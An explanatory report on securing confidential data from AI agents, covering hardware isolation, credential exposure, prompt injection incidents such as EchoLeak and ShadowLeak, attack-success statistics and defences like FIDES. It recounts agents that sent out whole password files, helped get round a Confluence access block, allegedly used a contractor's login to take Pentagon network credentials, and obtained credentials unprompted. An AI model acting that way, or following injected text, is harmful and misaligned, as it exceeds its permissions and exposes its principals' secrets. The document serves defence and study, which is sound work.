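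Someone who holds an attestation key taken from one machine can also use it to make an unprotected server look protected. Trail of Bits says Meta had to add controls on which processors its system trusts. These controls should reject a key taken from an unapproved processor, but they wouldn't help if a dishonest insider extracted one from an approved processor.

Attackers can exploit other flaws in trusted hardware without physical access. Unmitigated Risk lists one that Google found in February 2025 in how AMD processors check updates to their internal code. The flaw could allow a malicious update. Manufacturers can usually fix such flaws with an update, provided that users' devices refuse to connect to machines that haven't installed it.

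For these reasons, Knodel and colleagues say that providers shouldn't describe isolated processing as end-to-end encryption. Isolated processing is meant to keep out the same people, but it relies on hardware and physical security instead of well-tested mathematics. It is still a large improvement over sending readable messages to an ordinary server. A company might allow it for summaries of routine project chats but forbid it for discussions of a takeover.

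### Computing on encrypted messages

Fully homomorphic encryption would remove the need to trust the server's hardware with the messages, because the server never decrypts them. A simple form of RSA shows how it is possible to calculate with encrypted numbers. It encrypts a number *a* as *a*^*e* mod *n*, where *e* and *n* are public and "mod *n*" means the remainder after dividing by *n*. Multiplying two ciphertexts gives

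(*a*^*e*) × (*b*^*e*) = (*ab*)^*e* mod *n*

The result is the encrypted form of *ab*, although whoever did the multiplication never saw *a* or *b*. This works only for multiplication, but fully homomorphic encryption also supports addition, and the two operations are enough to build any computation, including a language model. For a function *f* and a message *m*, the server turns Encrypt(*m*) into Encrypt(*f*(*m*)), and only the user can decrypt the answer. Knodel and colleagues therefore regard this method as compatible with end-to-end encryption.

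The obstacle is cost. Zama, a company that develops the technology, estimates that running an average-sized language model this way costs about $5,000 per word. At that rate, a 100-word summary would cost $500,000, and the cost would have to fall 500,000-fold to reach one cent per word. The estimate dates from early 2025 at the latest, so the current figure may be lower. The method also doesn't by itself prove that the server ran the right model.

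### Messages that a company has to archive

Regulated firms often can't keep messages only on employees' phones. US securities rules, for instance, require brokers to keep their business communications for at least three years. A bank can't search or hand over messages that only its traders' phones can decrypt, and a trader could delete them. Firms therefore either forbid end-to-end encrypted apps for business or use archiving products that copy each message to a central store.

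Archiving products get messages in much the same ways as an AI assistant does. Some replace the standard app with a modified one that copies messages to the archive after decryption. Even if the firm encrypts the archive at rest, any account with permission can read it. A client who sees an ordinary encrypted chat may not know that the archive exists.

A copy of the messages gives attackers another target. In May 2025, a hacker broke into TeleMessage, which sold versions of Signal, WhatsApp and other apps that archived messages. The hacker obtained the contents of some customers' messages without having to break Signal's encryption.

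An AI assistant with access to a firm's message archive can search years of conversations without access to anyone's phone, and Signal's screenshot block does not prevent this. A firm that must keep an archive can encrypt it with a separate key, leave it out of the index that its general assistant searches, and let only compliance staff open it. It can also delete messages when the legally required retention period ends, along with any summaries and search indexes made from them.

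## Passwords, tokens and keys within an agent's reach

A firm that encrypts its message archive under a separate key still has to let a few accounts use that key. Anyone who obtains a credential for one of those accounts can read the archive, and so can an AI agent that finds the credential in a file.

In April 2026, an outside attacker used accounts to get at encrypted data held by the web hosting company Vercel, without having to break the cipher. Vercel stores its customers' environment variables, the settings a program reads when it starts, which often include passwords. Vercel (2026) says the attacker took over an employee's account and from there was able to "enumerate and decrypt" variables that the company classed as non-sensitive.

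### Kinds of credential

Before a storage service decrypts a file, it checks that the credential in the request is genuine and still valid, and that the credential's account is allowed to read the file, but it doesn't check the purpose of the request.

An agent can come across several kinds of credential, as well as permissions that come with an account.

| Kind | What it allows | Where an agent may find it |
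|---|---|---|
| Password | Logging in as a person or program | Configuration files, notes, chat histories |
| API key or personal access token | Using a service through a program instead of the login page, often for months | Configuration files, environment variables, stored code |
| OAuth token | Using data that someone agreed to share with an outside application | Connectors between an AI product and other services |
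| Service account credential | Acting as an account that the company created for a program | Servers and automated jobs |
| Decryption permission | Having a key management service decrypt data | Attached to an account, with no secret text to find |

An agent that obtains any credential for an account also gets that account's permissions, including any permission to decrypt data. The agent may not need to search for a credential, because a cloud server can supply the programs running on it with credentials for a service account. An agent on that server may be able to decrypt files even though nobody gave it a password.

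OAuth is a standard for sharing data with an application without giving it a password. A person approves a list of permissions, and the application receives an access token, which usually expires within hours. It often also receives a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens.

The permissions can be very broad. The Vercel break-in began at Context.ai, which makes an AI office tool. The security company Trend Micro traces it to malicious software that infected Context.ai in about February 2026. According to a Context.ai statement in The Hacker News (2026), at least one Vercel employee had signed up for the tool with a work account and granted it "Allow All" permissions. Vercel's settings appear to have allowed this. Requiring an administrator to approve such grants would have been an obvious safeguard.

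### Why credentials pile up

Many programs have to log in when nobody is there to type a password, so engineers put the password in a configuration file or an environment variable. A program normally passes all its environment variables to any program it starts. An agent started from a command line therefore usually inherits every secret set there, and so do the commands the agent runs.

Credentials also end up in stored code. Krebs on Security's *CISA Admin Leaked AWS GovCloud Keys on Github* (2026) describes how a contractor for CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, leaked keys on GitHub, a site for storing code. A security expert suspects that the contractor was using the site to synchronise files between a work laptop and a home computer. The leak did not involve AI, but an agent asked to tidy up those files could have read the keys.

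Credentials end up in chat histories because people paste in a key or an error log when asking for help, and an agent's saved history can contain them too. Connectors store a token for each customer or user who has linked an account, so a thief who breaks into one connector company may gain access to hundreds of other companies.

Attackers who get into a network often look for leftover credentials to go further. AI models can do this without being asked. Nextgov's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (2026) describes one case, the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion, in which OpenAI's agents obtained credentials.

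### A password file sent out ten times

NordLayer, a security vendor, found two cases using AI Scout, its tool for observing AI use at work. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes both cases without naming the companies.

In one case, a quality assurance engineer asked an AI coding assistant to examine proposed software changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to a configuration file containing an access token for GitLab, a service for storing and reviewing code. The file also held passwords for the company's live systems, a token for the human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. The assistant read the whole file in 10 sessions over three weeks, each time sending its contents to an outside AI service.

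The assistant needed only one entry, but it retrieved the entire file. When it later worked on a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file, it retrieved all the computer's environment variables instead, exposing more passwords. It then reported the leak and recommended replacing the credentials, which was good advice because a company can't be sure who has read a leaked password.

TechRadar mentions no misuse of the passwords. If the outside service was the company that ran the model, the damage depends on how long that company kept the text and who could read it. If the GitLab token had been in its own file, the same instructions would have exposed only that token instead of the company's production passwords.

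The other case concerned Confluence, a service for internal documents. The company's official connection, which used the Model Context Protocol, appeared to block the assistant from certain pages. The employee asked whether creating an API token would provide another way in, and the assistant confirmed that it worked. The assistant could then retrieve documents that were unavailable through the official connection, because the company hadn't stopped employees from creating personal tokens.

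Vakaris Noreika of NordLayer blames agents for not knowing company rules or remembering them between sessions. People contributed at least as much in these two cases. Someone wrote the instructions that pointed to the password file, and the employee, not the assistant, suggested the way around the Confluence block. Two cases selected by a security vendor can't show how often such leaks happen.

### The Pentagon contractor allegation

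On 29 October 2026, Wired published a more serious allegation about the consulting company Accenture, which denies it. Constantin (2026) summarises the story in *Accenture contractor’s Claude agent ran on a Pentagon network*, published by The Next Web, and notes that The Next Web has not verified it.

Unnamed sources told Wired that an Accenture contractor connected a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to a Pentagon system used by several intelligence agencies. The system held sensitive but unclassified information and ran on NIPRNet, the Pentagon's unclassified network, which connects to the internet but is heavily secured.

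By this account, the contractor gave the agent their login credentials so that it could write code and set up cloud servers. With them, the agent gained administrative access and bypassed the normal login controls. It ran for two months and appears to have sent the credentials, passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. NIST had flagged the site as high-risk because of a flaw that could let hackers steer a coding agent into stealing credentials. The sources also say that Accenture did not initially report the incident to the government, although contractors must report cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours.

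Accenture told Wired that the allegations "were thoroughly and independently investigated and found to be without merit." It added that it had met all its legal and contractual obligations. The Pentagon said it does not comment on the status of its networks.

Outsiders can't check either version, because Wired's sources are anonymous and Accenture did not say who carried out the investigation. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* adds that Accenture did not clarify whether it was denying the connection and the transfer of data. No public evidence shows that anyone exploited the website's flaw, or that the 72-hour rule applied to this incident. According to The Vanguard USA's *Contractor's Claude agent ran on a DOD network, WIRED says*, Wired found no indication that hackers had entered a classified system.

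TechRadar's *'It’s 100 percent a national security threat'* is less careful than the other accounts, calling the leak of login credentials confirmed when the others report only that it appears to have happened.

If the sources are right, the contractor's login gave the agent far more access than it should have had, and nothing stopped an unapproved agent from using it. A separate account with narrow permissions would have limited the data at risk. Accenture disputes the sources' account, and if it is right, the case isn't evidence of how agents leak credentials.

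### The Salesloft Drift breach

In the best-documented case, a thief stole OAuth tokens from Drift, a Salesloft chatbot that businesses put on their websites to talk to visitors. Drift held the tokens because many of these businesses had connected it to their accounts on Salesforce, a service for keeping customer records. There is no sign that the AI itself did anything wrong.

Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, set out what Google's threat researchers and its security company Mandiant found. Salesloft's *Trust Center* gives Mandiant's later findings about how the thief got the tokens. Together they describe four stages:

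1. Between March and June 2025, the thief had access to Salesloft's GitHub account and downloaded code. Mandiant found that the thief used personal access tokens to look for secrets, and also took secrets stored in environment variables.
2. The thief entered Drift's AWS environment and took the OAuth tokens for customers' connected services.
3. From 8 August until at least 18 August, the thief used these tokens to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts.
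4. The thief searched the exported data for more credentials, including AWS keys and passwords.

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Larsen and colleagues judge that the thief mainly wanted credentials, which could give access to other systems. They found no vulnerability in Salesforce's core platform, as the thief had used valid tokens.

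CyberScoop pointed out in September 2025 that Salesloft had not explained how the thief got into its GitHub account. Mandiant's closing summary of the investigation mentions the personal access tokens but not how the thief obtained them.

The thief also used tokens for Drift's email connection to read mail from a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Only accounts connected to Drift were at risk, so the thief couldn't use these tokens to read other mailboxes at the same companies.

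Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company that used Drift, reported that the thief took the text of its customer support cases, but not the attachments, in just over three minutes. Cloudflare then searched the stolen text and found 104 of its own API tokens. Customers sometimes paste such secrets into support requests, although Cloudflare doesn't ask for them. The company replaced all 104 tokens and found no suspicious activity connected with them.

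The stolen tokens worked from servers other than Drift's. Salesloft told customers that genuine Drift traffic came only from a known set of internet addresses. The thief exported Cloudflare's data from a rented server outside that set, so a rule accepting the token only from Drift's addresses would have blocked the export. Cloudflare now recommends such restrictions, but they offer less protection if the thief can send requests from inside the connector company's systems.

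### Vaults and short-lived credentials

A secret vault is a service that stores credentials in encrypted form and releases each one only to accounts that its policy allows. A program proves its identity to the vault and requests a particular credential. If the program runs on a cloud server, the cloud platform can confirm the server's identity to the vault, so the program does not need a stored password to log in.

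With a vault, the NordLayer assistant could have received the GitLab token without the production passwords. But once an agent fetches a secret with an ordinary tool, the vault no longer controls it, and the secret can reach the model's provider and the logs like any other text in the context window.

A short lifetime limits how long a leaked credential remains useful. If a thief copies a credential at a random point in its lifetime, it will keep working for half that lifetime on average, which is 45 days for a 90-day key and half an hour for a one-hour token. Cancelling a credential early also shortens this time. On 9 August 2025, the Drift thief tried a token belonging to a Cloudflare customer, but the attempt failed because the token was no longer valid or never had been.

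Half an hour is enough for a prepared thief, since Cloudflare's data took three minutes to export. But the thief had first entered Cloudflare's Salesforce account four and a half days earlier and spent much of that time exploring. Cloudflare has since begun changing the secrets for its connected services every week. If the day and time of the weekly change were chosen at random, it would have had about a two in three chance of falling between the first login and the export. The thief could have responded by exporting sooner, or by stealing the replacement token from Drift.

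The Drift thief also stole refresh tokens, so shortening the life of the access tokens would not have been enough. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked both kinds of token. Salesloft later shortened login sessions on its internal systems and stopped using personal access tokens for GitHub.

### Brokers that keep the secret from the model

A credential broker is a program that makes authenticated requests on an agent's behalf. Suppose the NordLayer assistant had used one to read a proposed change in GitLab:

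1. The model's output asks for the change by its number and contains no credential.
2. The agent's controlling program sends this request to the broker, which runs under a separate account.
3. The broker checks whether this agent may perform this operation on this project.
4. The broker gets the GitLab token from a vault, adds it to the request and sends the request to GitLab.
5. GitLab checks the token and returns the change.
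6. The broker removes any credentials from the reply and passes the rest to the agent.

The model never receives the token, so it can't repeat the token in an answer or save it in memory. A short-lived token adds protection in case the broker leaks it.

To keep the token separate from the agent, the broker has to run under an account the agent can't use. Otherwise the agent may be able to read the broker's files and find the token there. The broker also has to limit each credential to a fixed destination, or a request to another website could carry the GitLab token.

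A broker also concentrates risk. Drift worked somewhat like one, because it held customers' tokens and made requests on their behalf, and the thief took many companies' tokens from one place. A company that runs its own broker avoids storing its tokens alongside those of hundreds of other businesses, but it has to guard that broker as closely as a key management service.

### Misuse of the access itself

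Hiding a credential from an agent doesn't stop the agent from misusing the data it unlocks. An agent with brokered access to a payroll archive can still request every salary file and paste the figures into an email. The broker adds the credential to any request its rules allow, whether the agent is doing its job, has made a mistake or is following an outsider's instructions. Narrow rules reduce the possible harm, for instance by allowing the agent to read one department's files but not export the archive.

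In the Pentagon case, if Wired's sources are right, a broker could have kept the contractor's credentials from the agent, but it might not have protected the network map. An agent with administrative access could have built a map from information it was allowed to read and sent it out without seeing a password.

A broker also needs to be the only route. In NordLayer's Confluence case, the company's official connection had restrictions, but a personal token bypassed them. Companies can stop employees from creating such tokens or require approval for them. They also need to make the approved route good enough for employees to do their work, or employees will keep looking for ways around it.

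The AI Now Institute doubts that limiting an agent's autonomy can fully solve problems that come from the model's design. It advises against using any agent that takes in untrusted data if it can also run arbitrary code or access security-critical systems. Many coding agents fit that description, so a company following the advice would have to give them up or change them substantially. An agent that can only look up an order's delivery date through a broker could fall outside it. A company that keeps its coding agents can still leave bulk exports and password changes out of the actions its broker allows, so that a person has to carry them out.

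## Agents misdirected by text they read

A credential broker can hide a password from an agent, but it still carries out any request its rules allow, including one caused by an outsider. Outsiders can cause such requests through prompt injection, by planting text that the model treats as an instruction. Researchers call the injection *indirect* when the text is in material the agent fetches during its work. Indirect injection is the main concern for a company's mail and archives because the attacker doesn't need an account.

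### Instructions and data in one stream

An agent's controlling program keeps the conversation as a list of messages, each marked as coming from the developer, the user, the model or a tool. Costa, Köpf and colleagues explain in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) that the program then joins the list into a single string before giving it to the model. An employee's request and a sentence from a stranger's email therefore reach the model as parts of the same text.

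Markers in the model's input separate the user's messages from the contents of a fetched file, and developers train models to give the user's messages more weight. But this learned behaviour can fail on wording that the training didn't cover. Language models have no equivalent of the separate inputs that let a database program receive a command and a customer's name without ever running the name as a command.

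An agent can't simply ignore every instruction it finds in data. An employee who asks it to complete today's tasks from a to-do list wants it to follow the instructions in that list. The agent has to work out which instructions the employee would endorse, and an attacker can write text that makes this hard.

### The confused deputy

Security specialists knew a version of this problem long before language models. In 1988, the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable software, on a computer that many customers shared. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory, where it recorded usage statistics. Customers could tell it where to save debugging information. One customer gave it the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

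The customer had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy. It has legitimate authority, and someone who lacks that authority induces it to act for them. The computer checked whether the compiler could write to the file, but not on whose behalf it was writing.

An AI agent can make the same mistake with a payroll archive. The archive's access check covers the agent's account, which has permission, but not the stranger whose email prompted the request. *From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists confused-deputy attacks among the threats that arise once agents can use tools. Agents are more exposed than Hardy's compiler, which took a file name from one place, because they may take direction from any text they read.

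Hardy proposed having the customer supply the permission along with the file name. A customer who couldn't open the billing file would then have had no permission to pass on. This remedy is harder to apply to an agent, because a single answer may draw on an employee's request, several colleagues' documents and an outsider's email.

### Three conditions for data theft

Prompt injection doesn't always lead to stolen data. For that, an agent needs three things at once, a combination that the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta":

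- **Access to private data**, such as a mailbox or an archive that the storage service decrypts on request.
- **Exposure to outsiders' text**, such as incoming mail or web pages.
- **A channel out**, meaning some action whose effects an outsider can observe.

An attacker can steal data by misdirecting an agent only if the agent has access to confidential data, reads text written by outsiders and can send information out. An agent that reads the archive and incoming mail but can't send anything might give its user a false answer, but the attacker receives nothing. An agent that browses the web and sends mail without access to company data has nothing confidential to send. If an agent works only on documents written by staff, outsiders can't put instructions in the text it reads, as long as nobody pastes an outsider's text into those documents.

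The channel out is the easiest to overlook, because it needn't be a tool for sending messages. Data can also leave in the address of a web page the agent requests, or in a link in its answer. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, found in February 2024, that let a phishing email make Copilot retrieve sensitive information from the user's inbox and hide it in a link. If the user clicked the link, the data went to the attacker's server. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July. Amazon dealt with a similar weakness in its business assistant, Amazon Q, by no longer displaying links, which removed the channel but didn't change the assistant's access to data.

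### EchoLeak

In 2025, the security company Aim Security found EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Copilot that let an attacker take data without the victim clicking anything. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) traces the flaw to three conditions. The attacker could send the victim an email, Copilot could search the company's content, and Copilot's answer could trigger a request that the attacker could observe. In Aim Security's test, Copilot retrieved data from outside the malicious email and encoded it in such a request.

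The flaw put at risk any data Copilot could retrieve for that employee. Copilot's permission-filtered search gave no protection, because the employee was allowed to see the data. Encryption at rest did not help either, because Microsoft's service had already decrypted the data. Messages encrypted with S/MIME should have stayed unreadable, because Copilot doesn't have the key.

Aim Security reported that its attack got past several filters in succession, each of which looked for a known sign of an attack. A classifier meant to recognise injected instructions treated the email as ordinary correspondence. A filter that removes links to outside sites missed the form of link that Copilot produced. A restriction on which sites could receive automatic requests also failed, because it allowed requests to a Microsoft service that could forward them.

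Microsoft fixed the flaw in its own service and reported no known use of it against customers. It rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study, describes it in its title as the first "real-world" attack of its kind on a production system. "Real-world" is a fair description of the product, which companies were using, but the only known thefts were the researchers' own tests.

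A related flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. Hidden text in an email could make the agent find sensitive messages and send their contents to an attacker's website. The agent sent the data from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its own computers and network might not have detected this. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites no evidence of victims here either.

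### How often attacks succeed

Early tests showed that the success rate of hijacking depends heavily on the attacker. In a NIST test published in January 2025, the strongest existing attack hijacked an agent in 11% of cases. After specialists wrote new attacks for that agent, the best one succeeded in 81%. The model in that test is long out of date, but the gap explains why evaluators now prefer attackers who adapt to the model being tested.

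The security company Gray Swan later tested newer models in a public contest. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. Each contestant controlled one piece of text that the agent would read, such as an email or a comment in a code file. To win, they usually had to make the agent take a particular harmful action and hide this from the user in its final answer.

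Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more resistant. Some attack strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against models from several companies, so an attacker can sometimes develop an attack on one model and use it on another.

The contest was in some ways easier than a real attack, because contestants saw the conversation before they wrote their text and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. However, contestants also had to conceal the attack, which made the task harder, and a real attacker who needs only one email may not care whether the victim finds out afterwards.

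Newer models do better. Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports results on 1,130 attacks from a later round of the contest, chosen because they worked on many models. Within 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of OpenAI's model. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison, but Gray Swan built the test with British and American government institutes. Anthropic also ran its own models without their extra safeguards, while the competitors' public versions may have included some.

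A model that resists attacks in one setting may not resist them in another. Claude Mythos 5 was nearly as resistant as Opus 5 in the Gray Swan test, with an attack success rate of 2.6% within 15 attempts. But when it operated a web browser without safeguards, 29.7% of attacks succeeded, compared with 3.7% for Opus 5 and 0.93% for the smaller Claude Sonnet 5. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rarely failed when an attack came directly through the chat, but failed more often when it came through tools and outside content. A company that wants an agent to read incoming mail needs test results for that kind of work.

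### What repetition does to a small chance

An attacker can send many messages, so a low success rate for each one can still add up to a serious risk. If each malicious message succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. The chance that *k* messages all fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each of 200 messages independently has a 1% chance of misdirecting an agent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. That falls to 33% if the chance per message is 0.2%, and to 2% if it is 0.01%. Anthropic described a success rate of about 1% for attacks on its browser extension as "meaningful risk".

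The formula assumes that attempts are independent, meaning that one failure does not change the chance that the next attempt succeeds. Real attempts are seldom independent. If an attacker sends the same email to 200 employees who use the same agent, it will tend to work on most of them or on none. Suppose that 1% of attack texts always work and the rest never do. A given text then has a 1% chance of succeeding at least once, however many copies the attacker sends, but a text that works compromises all 200 employees. The average number of successes is two, the same as if each copy had an independent 1% chance of working.

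Readers can compare the formula with measured results in Anthropic's system cards. The coding figures for Opus 4.8 also appear in that model's *System Card* (2026).

| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan test | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan test | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan test | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
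| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 57.5% |

The formula's predictions are too high in every row, probably because it applies the average chance of success to every scenario, when some are easy to attack and others are nearly immune. Suppose an attack had a 2% chance per attempt in half of the scenarios and no chance in the rest, for an average of 1%. After 200 attempts at each scenario, the attacker would have succeeded in nearly all of the first half and none of the second, or about 49% overall, but the formula would predict 87%.

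This is limited reassurance for a company whose agent is in the vulnerable half. The formula can also give too low a figure, because an attacker who learns from each failure may improve. Anthropic points out that repeated attempts increase the chance that somebody notices, but that depends on the company looking for them.

### Training and filters

The most common defence is to make each attack less likely to work. Developers train models on examples of injected instructions, and add filters that check text before the model reads it or actions before they are carried out. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft combines carefully written developer instructions, detection software and a technique called spotlighting, which sets untrusted text apart so the model can recognise it more easily.

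Anthropic uses "probes", small detectors that check whatever a tool returns for injected instructions before the model acts on it. In the coding test, probes cut the success rate against Opus 5 from 0.56% to 0.18% of attempts. Some products also have a setting called auto mode, which adds a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. With auto mode on, none of the attacks in 129 browser scenarios succeeded against Opus 5.

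The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasts this result with OpenAI's admission the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved. The headline goes further than the evidence. With no successes in 129 scenarios, the true rate across similar scenarios could still be as high as 2.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Professional testers had also developed these attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, so the result doesn't show how well attacks developed against Opus 5 would work. Anthropic was still setting up a contest to develop such attacks when it published the figures.

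Filters can also be less effective than their headline figures suggest. Meta's LlamaFirewall combines a classifier with a program that checks whether an agent is still doing its task. VentureBeat reports that it cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.75% on AgentDojo, but AgentDojo's 97 agent tasks and its attacks are public. In Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.8 operating a computer, safeguards lowered the success rate of a single attempt from 7.14% to 5.11%. They made no significant difference to an attacker with 200 attempts, who succeeded in about half of the scenarios either way. Dziemian and colleagues note that adaptive attackers have defeated defences with reported attack success rates of 0%.

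Stricter filters catch more attacks but also block more legitimate work, since a supplier's email may contain instructions for good reason. Asking the user to approve doubtful actions again relies on reviewers who get tired. Training and filters are worth having because they make attacks harder, but they can't guarantee that a particular file will stay inside the company.

### Keeping the planner away from untrusted text

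Another approach limits what a model can do if outsiders' text misdirects it. In 2023, Willison proposed the Dual LLM pattern, which divides the work between two models. One reads untrusted text but has no tools, and the other decides which tools to use without ever seeing that text. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) names two systems that use this pattern: CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich presented in 2025, and FIDES, which Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft.

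In CaMeL, the planner turns the user's request into a short program before the agent fetches any data. An ordinary interpreter then runs the program. If an employee asks the agent to summarise three emails and send the summary to a named person, the program fetches the emails, passes them to the second model and sends the result to that person. Text in the emails can't add a step, because the planner has already written the steps.

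The planner refers to the emails by a label, which programmers call a variable, so it can give instructions about them without reading them. Its instruction amounts to "send the text labelled 2 to Ben", and the controlling program inserts the actual text only when it carries out the instruction.

This works well for tasks whose steps don't depend on the data, which Costa and colleagues define as tasks that the same sequence of tool calls can complete no matter what the files contain. Examples are forwarding the three latest emails, or summarising them if the second model writes the summary. Completing today's items on a to-do list doesn't qualify, because the planner would have to read the items to choose the steps.

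Separation also doesn't prevent an outsider's email from deceiving the second model into writing a false summary, such as one that leaves out a delay or reports a payment that nobody approved. And it doesn't by itself determine who may receive the result. An employee could, in good faith, ask the agent to send a summary of confidential files to a mailing list that includes outsiders.

### Labels that follow the data

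Information-flow control governs who may receive what data. In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) traces the idea to the computer scientist Dorothy Denning, who showed in the 1970s that a system can assign data to security classes and define which class may flow to which.

FIDES gives every piece of data two labels. The *confidentiality* label lists who may read it, and the *integrity* label records whether it came only from trusted sources. When the agent combines data, the result's confidentiality label lists only the people who may read every source, and its integrity label marks it as untrusted if any source is untrusted.

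The flow rule is that data may go to a destination only if the destination's label permits every source that shaped the data. Suppose that *n* sources shaped a summary, that *S*₁ to *S*ₙ are the sets of people allowed to read each one, and that *R* is the set of people who can read the destination. The agent may send the summary only if

*R* ⊆ *S*₁ ∩ *S*₂ ∩ … ∩ *S*ₙ

Everyone at the destination must be on every source's list. A second rule lets the agent take an action with real consequences, such as sending mail, only if trusted data alone led it to do so.

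An ordinary program checks both rules before each tool call. It compares only the labels, so it doesn't need to recognise an attack or understand the text, and the model can't override the result.

### One mail summary, step by step

Suppose Ana asks her agent to summarise the latest emails about a project and send the summary to her manager, Ben. One of the three such emails in her mailbox is from an attacker who wants the agent to forward confidential mail to an outside address.

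| Source | Who may read it | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's request | Anyone | Yes |
| Carla's email about the budget | Ana, Ben, Carla | Yes |
| Dev's email about the schedule | Ana, Ben, Dev | Yes |
| The attacker's email | Anyone | No |

1. The planner reads Ana's request and asks for the emails. So far, only trusted data has influenced it.
2. The mail tool returns the three emails with their labels. Showing them to the planner would make its context confidential and untrusted, so FIDES stores them in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name.
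3. The planner has the second model summarise the variable's contents. FIDES stores the summary in another variable and labels it untrusted, with Ana and Ben as its only permitted readers, because they are the only people on all the lists.
4. The planner asks to send the summary to Ben. The decision to send it and the choice of recipient both came from Ana's request, which is trusted, and Ben is a permitted reader. Both checks succeed, and the mail goes out.

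The attacker's text reached only the second model, which has no tool for sending mail. The attack would also fail in a simpler system where the planner reads the emails itself. If the planner tried to send the summary to the attacker, the system would block the message for either of two reasons: the decision would be untrusted, and the attacker wouldn't be a permitted reader. But the simpler system would also block the summary to Ben, because the planner would have read an untrusted email before deciding to send it. FIDES can send Ben the summary because it hides the emails from the planner.

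FIDES can also let the planner use a small amount of untrusted information. The planner can ask the second model a yes-or-no question, such as whether any email mentions a delay. The answer is a single bit, too little to contain an injected instruction, so a company's policy might allow the planner to act on it. An attacker could still make the answer wrong. The company would also have to limit the number of questions, since 20 answers have more than a million possible combinations.

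### Results and objections

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, where it stopped every prompt injection attack when given suitable policies. With the policy checks off, attacks succeeded against every design, including FIDES, so hiding data was not enough without the checks.

The main objection to such rules is that they block useful work. With the rules on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic planner when both used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 16% more with o1, a model that reasons at greater length. With the rules off, FIDES performed 6.3% worse than the basic planner because of its extra machinery. These figures suggest that the rules reduce performance less for better models, but both models date from 2024, and the test doesn't show how a 2026 model would do on a company's own work.

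The labels can also forbid things that an employee is entitled to do. If one of the project emails were open only to Ana and Carla, the summary could go only to Ana. Ana might be entitled to tell Ben what was in it, but the rule blocks deliberate disclosures as well as leaks. A company could relax the reader rule for decisions that come only from trusted sources, on the assumption that Ana meant what she asked for. This would let Ana send Ben the summary and still stop the attacker, but it would no longer catch Ana's own mistakes.

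*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) raises a different objection, claiming that the language model itself enforces the policies in FIDES, so an attacker could persuade it to break them. This conflicts with the design that Costa and colleagues published, in which the program running the agent checks calls against the policies and cancels any that fail. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) likewise describes the policies as deterministic, meaning that the same labels always give the same decision. The first paper's criticism of FIDES's assumptions about the attacker is stronger. FIDES assumes that the user's requests are trustworthy, so the trust rule doesn't protect against a dishonest employee, though the reader rule still applies.

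FIDES also doesn't stop some indirect leaks. If an agent books a meeting with lawyers only when a contract contains a certain clause, anyone who can see the calendar learns something about the contract. Preventing this completely would mean forbidding almost any visible action after the agent reads something confidential, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive. They also don't try to prevent leaks through timing and message size, such as the ones that revealed chatbot topics in Microsoft's traffic experiment.

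The flow rule depends on accurate labels. A company could copy them from its existing file permissions, but those are often too broad. If the board papers are marked as readable by all staff, the rule will let an agent send them to all staff. The company also has to route every tool through the checks, including any that employees connect themselves, and set separate policies for what each tool may do.

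For an agent with a narrow job, removing one of the three conditions may be simpler. A company could have one agent read incoming mail without access to the archive, and another search the archive without reading mail or contacting outside addresses. Employees would have to copy information between the two, and a tired employee may paste in an outsider's text without reading it.

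## Models that exceed their authority unprompted

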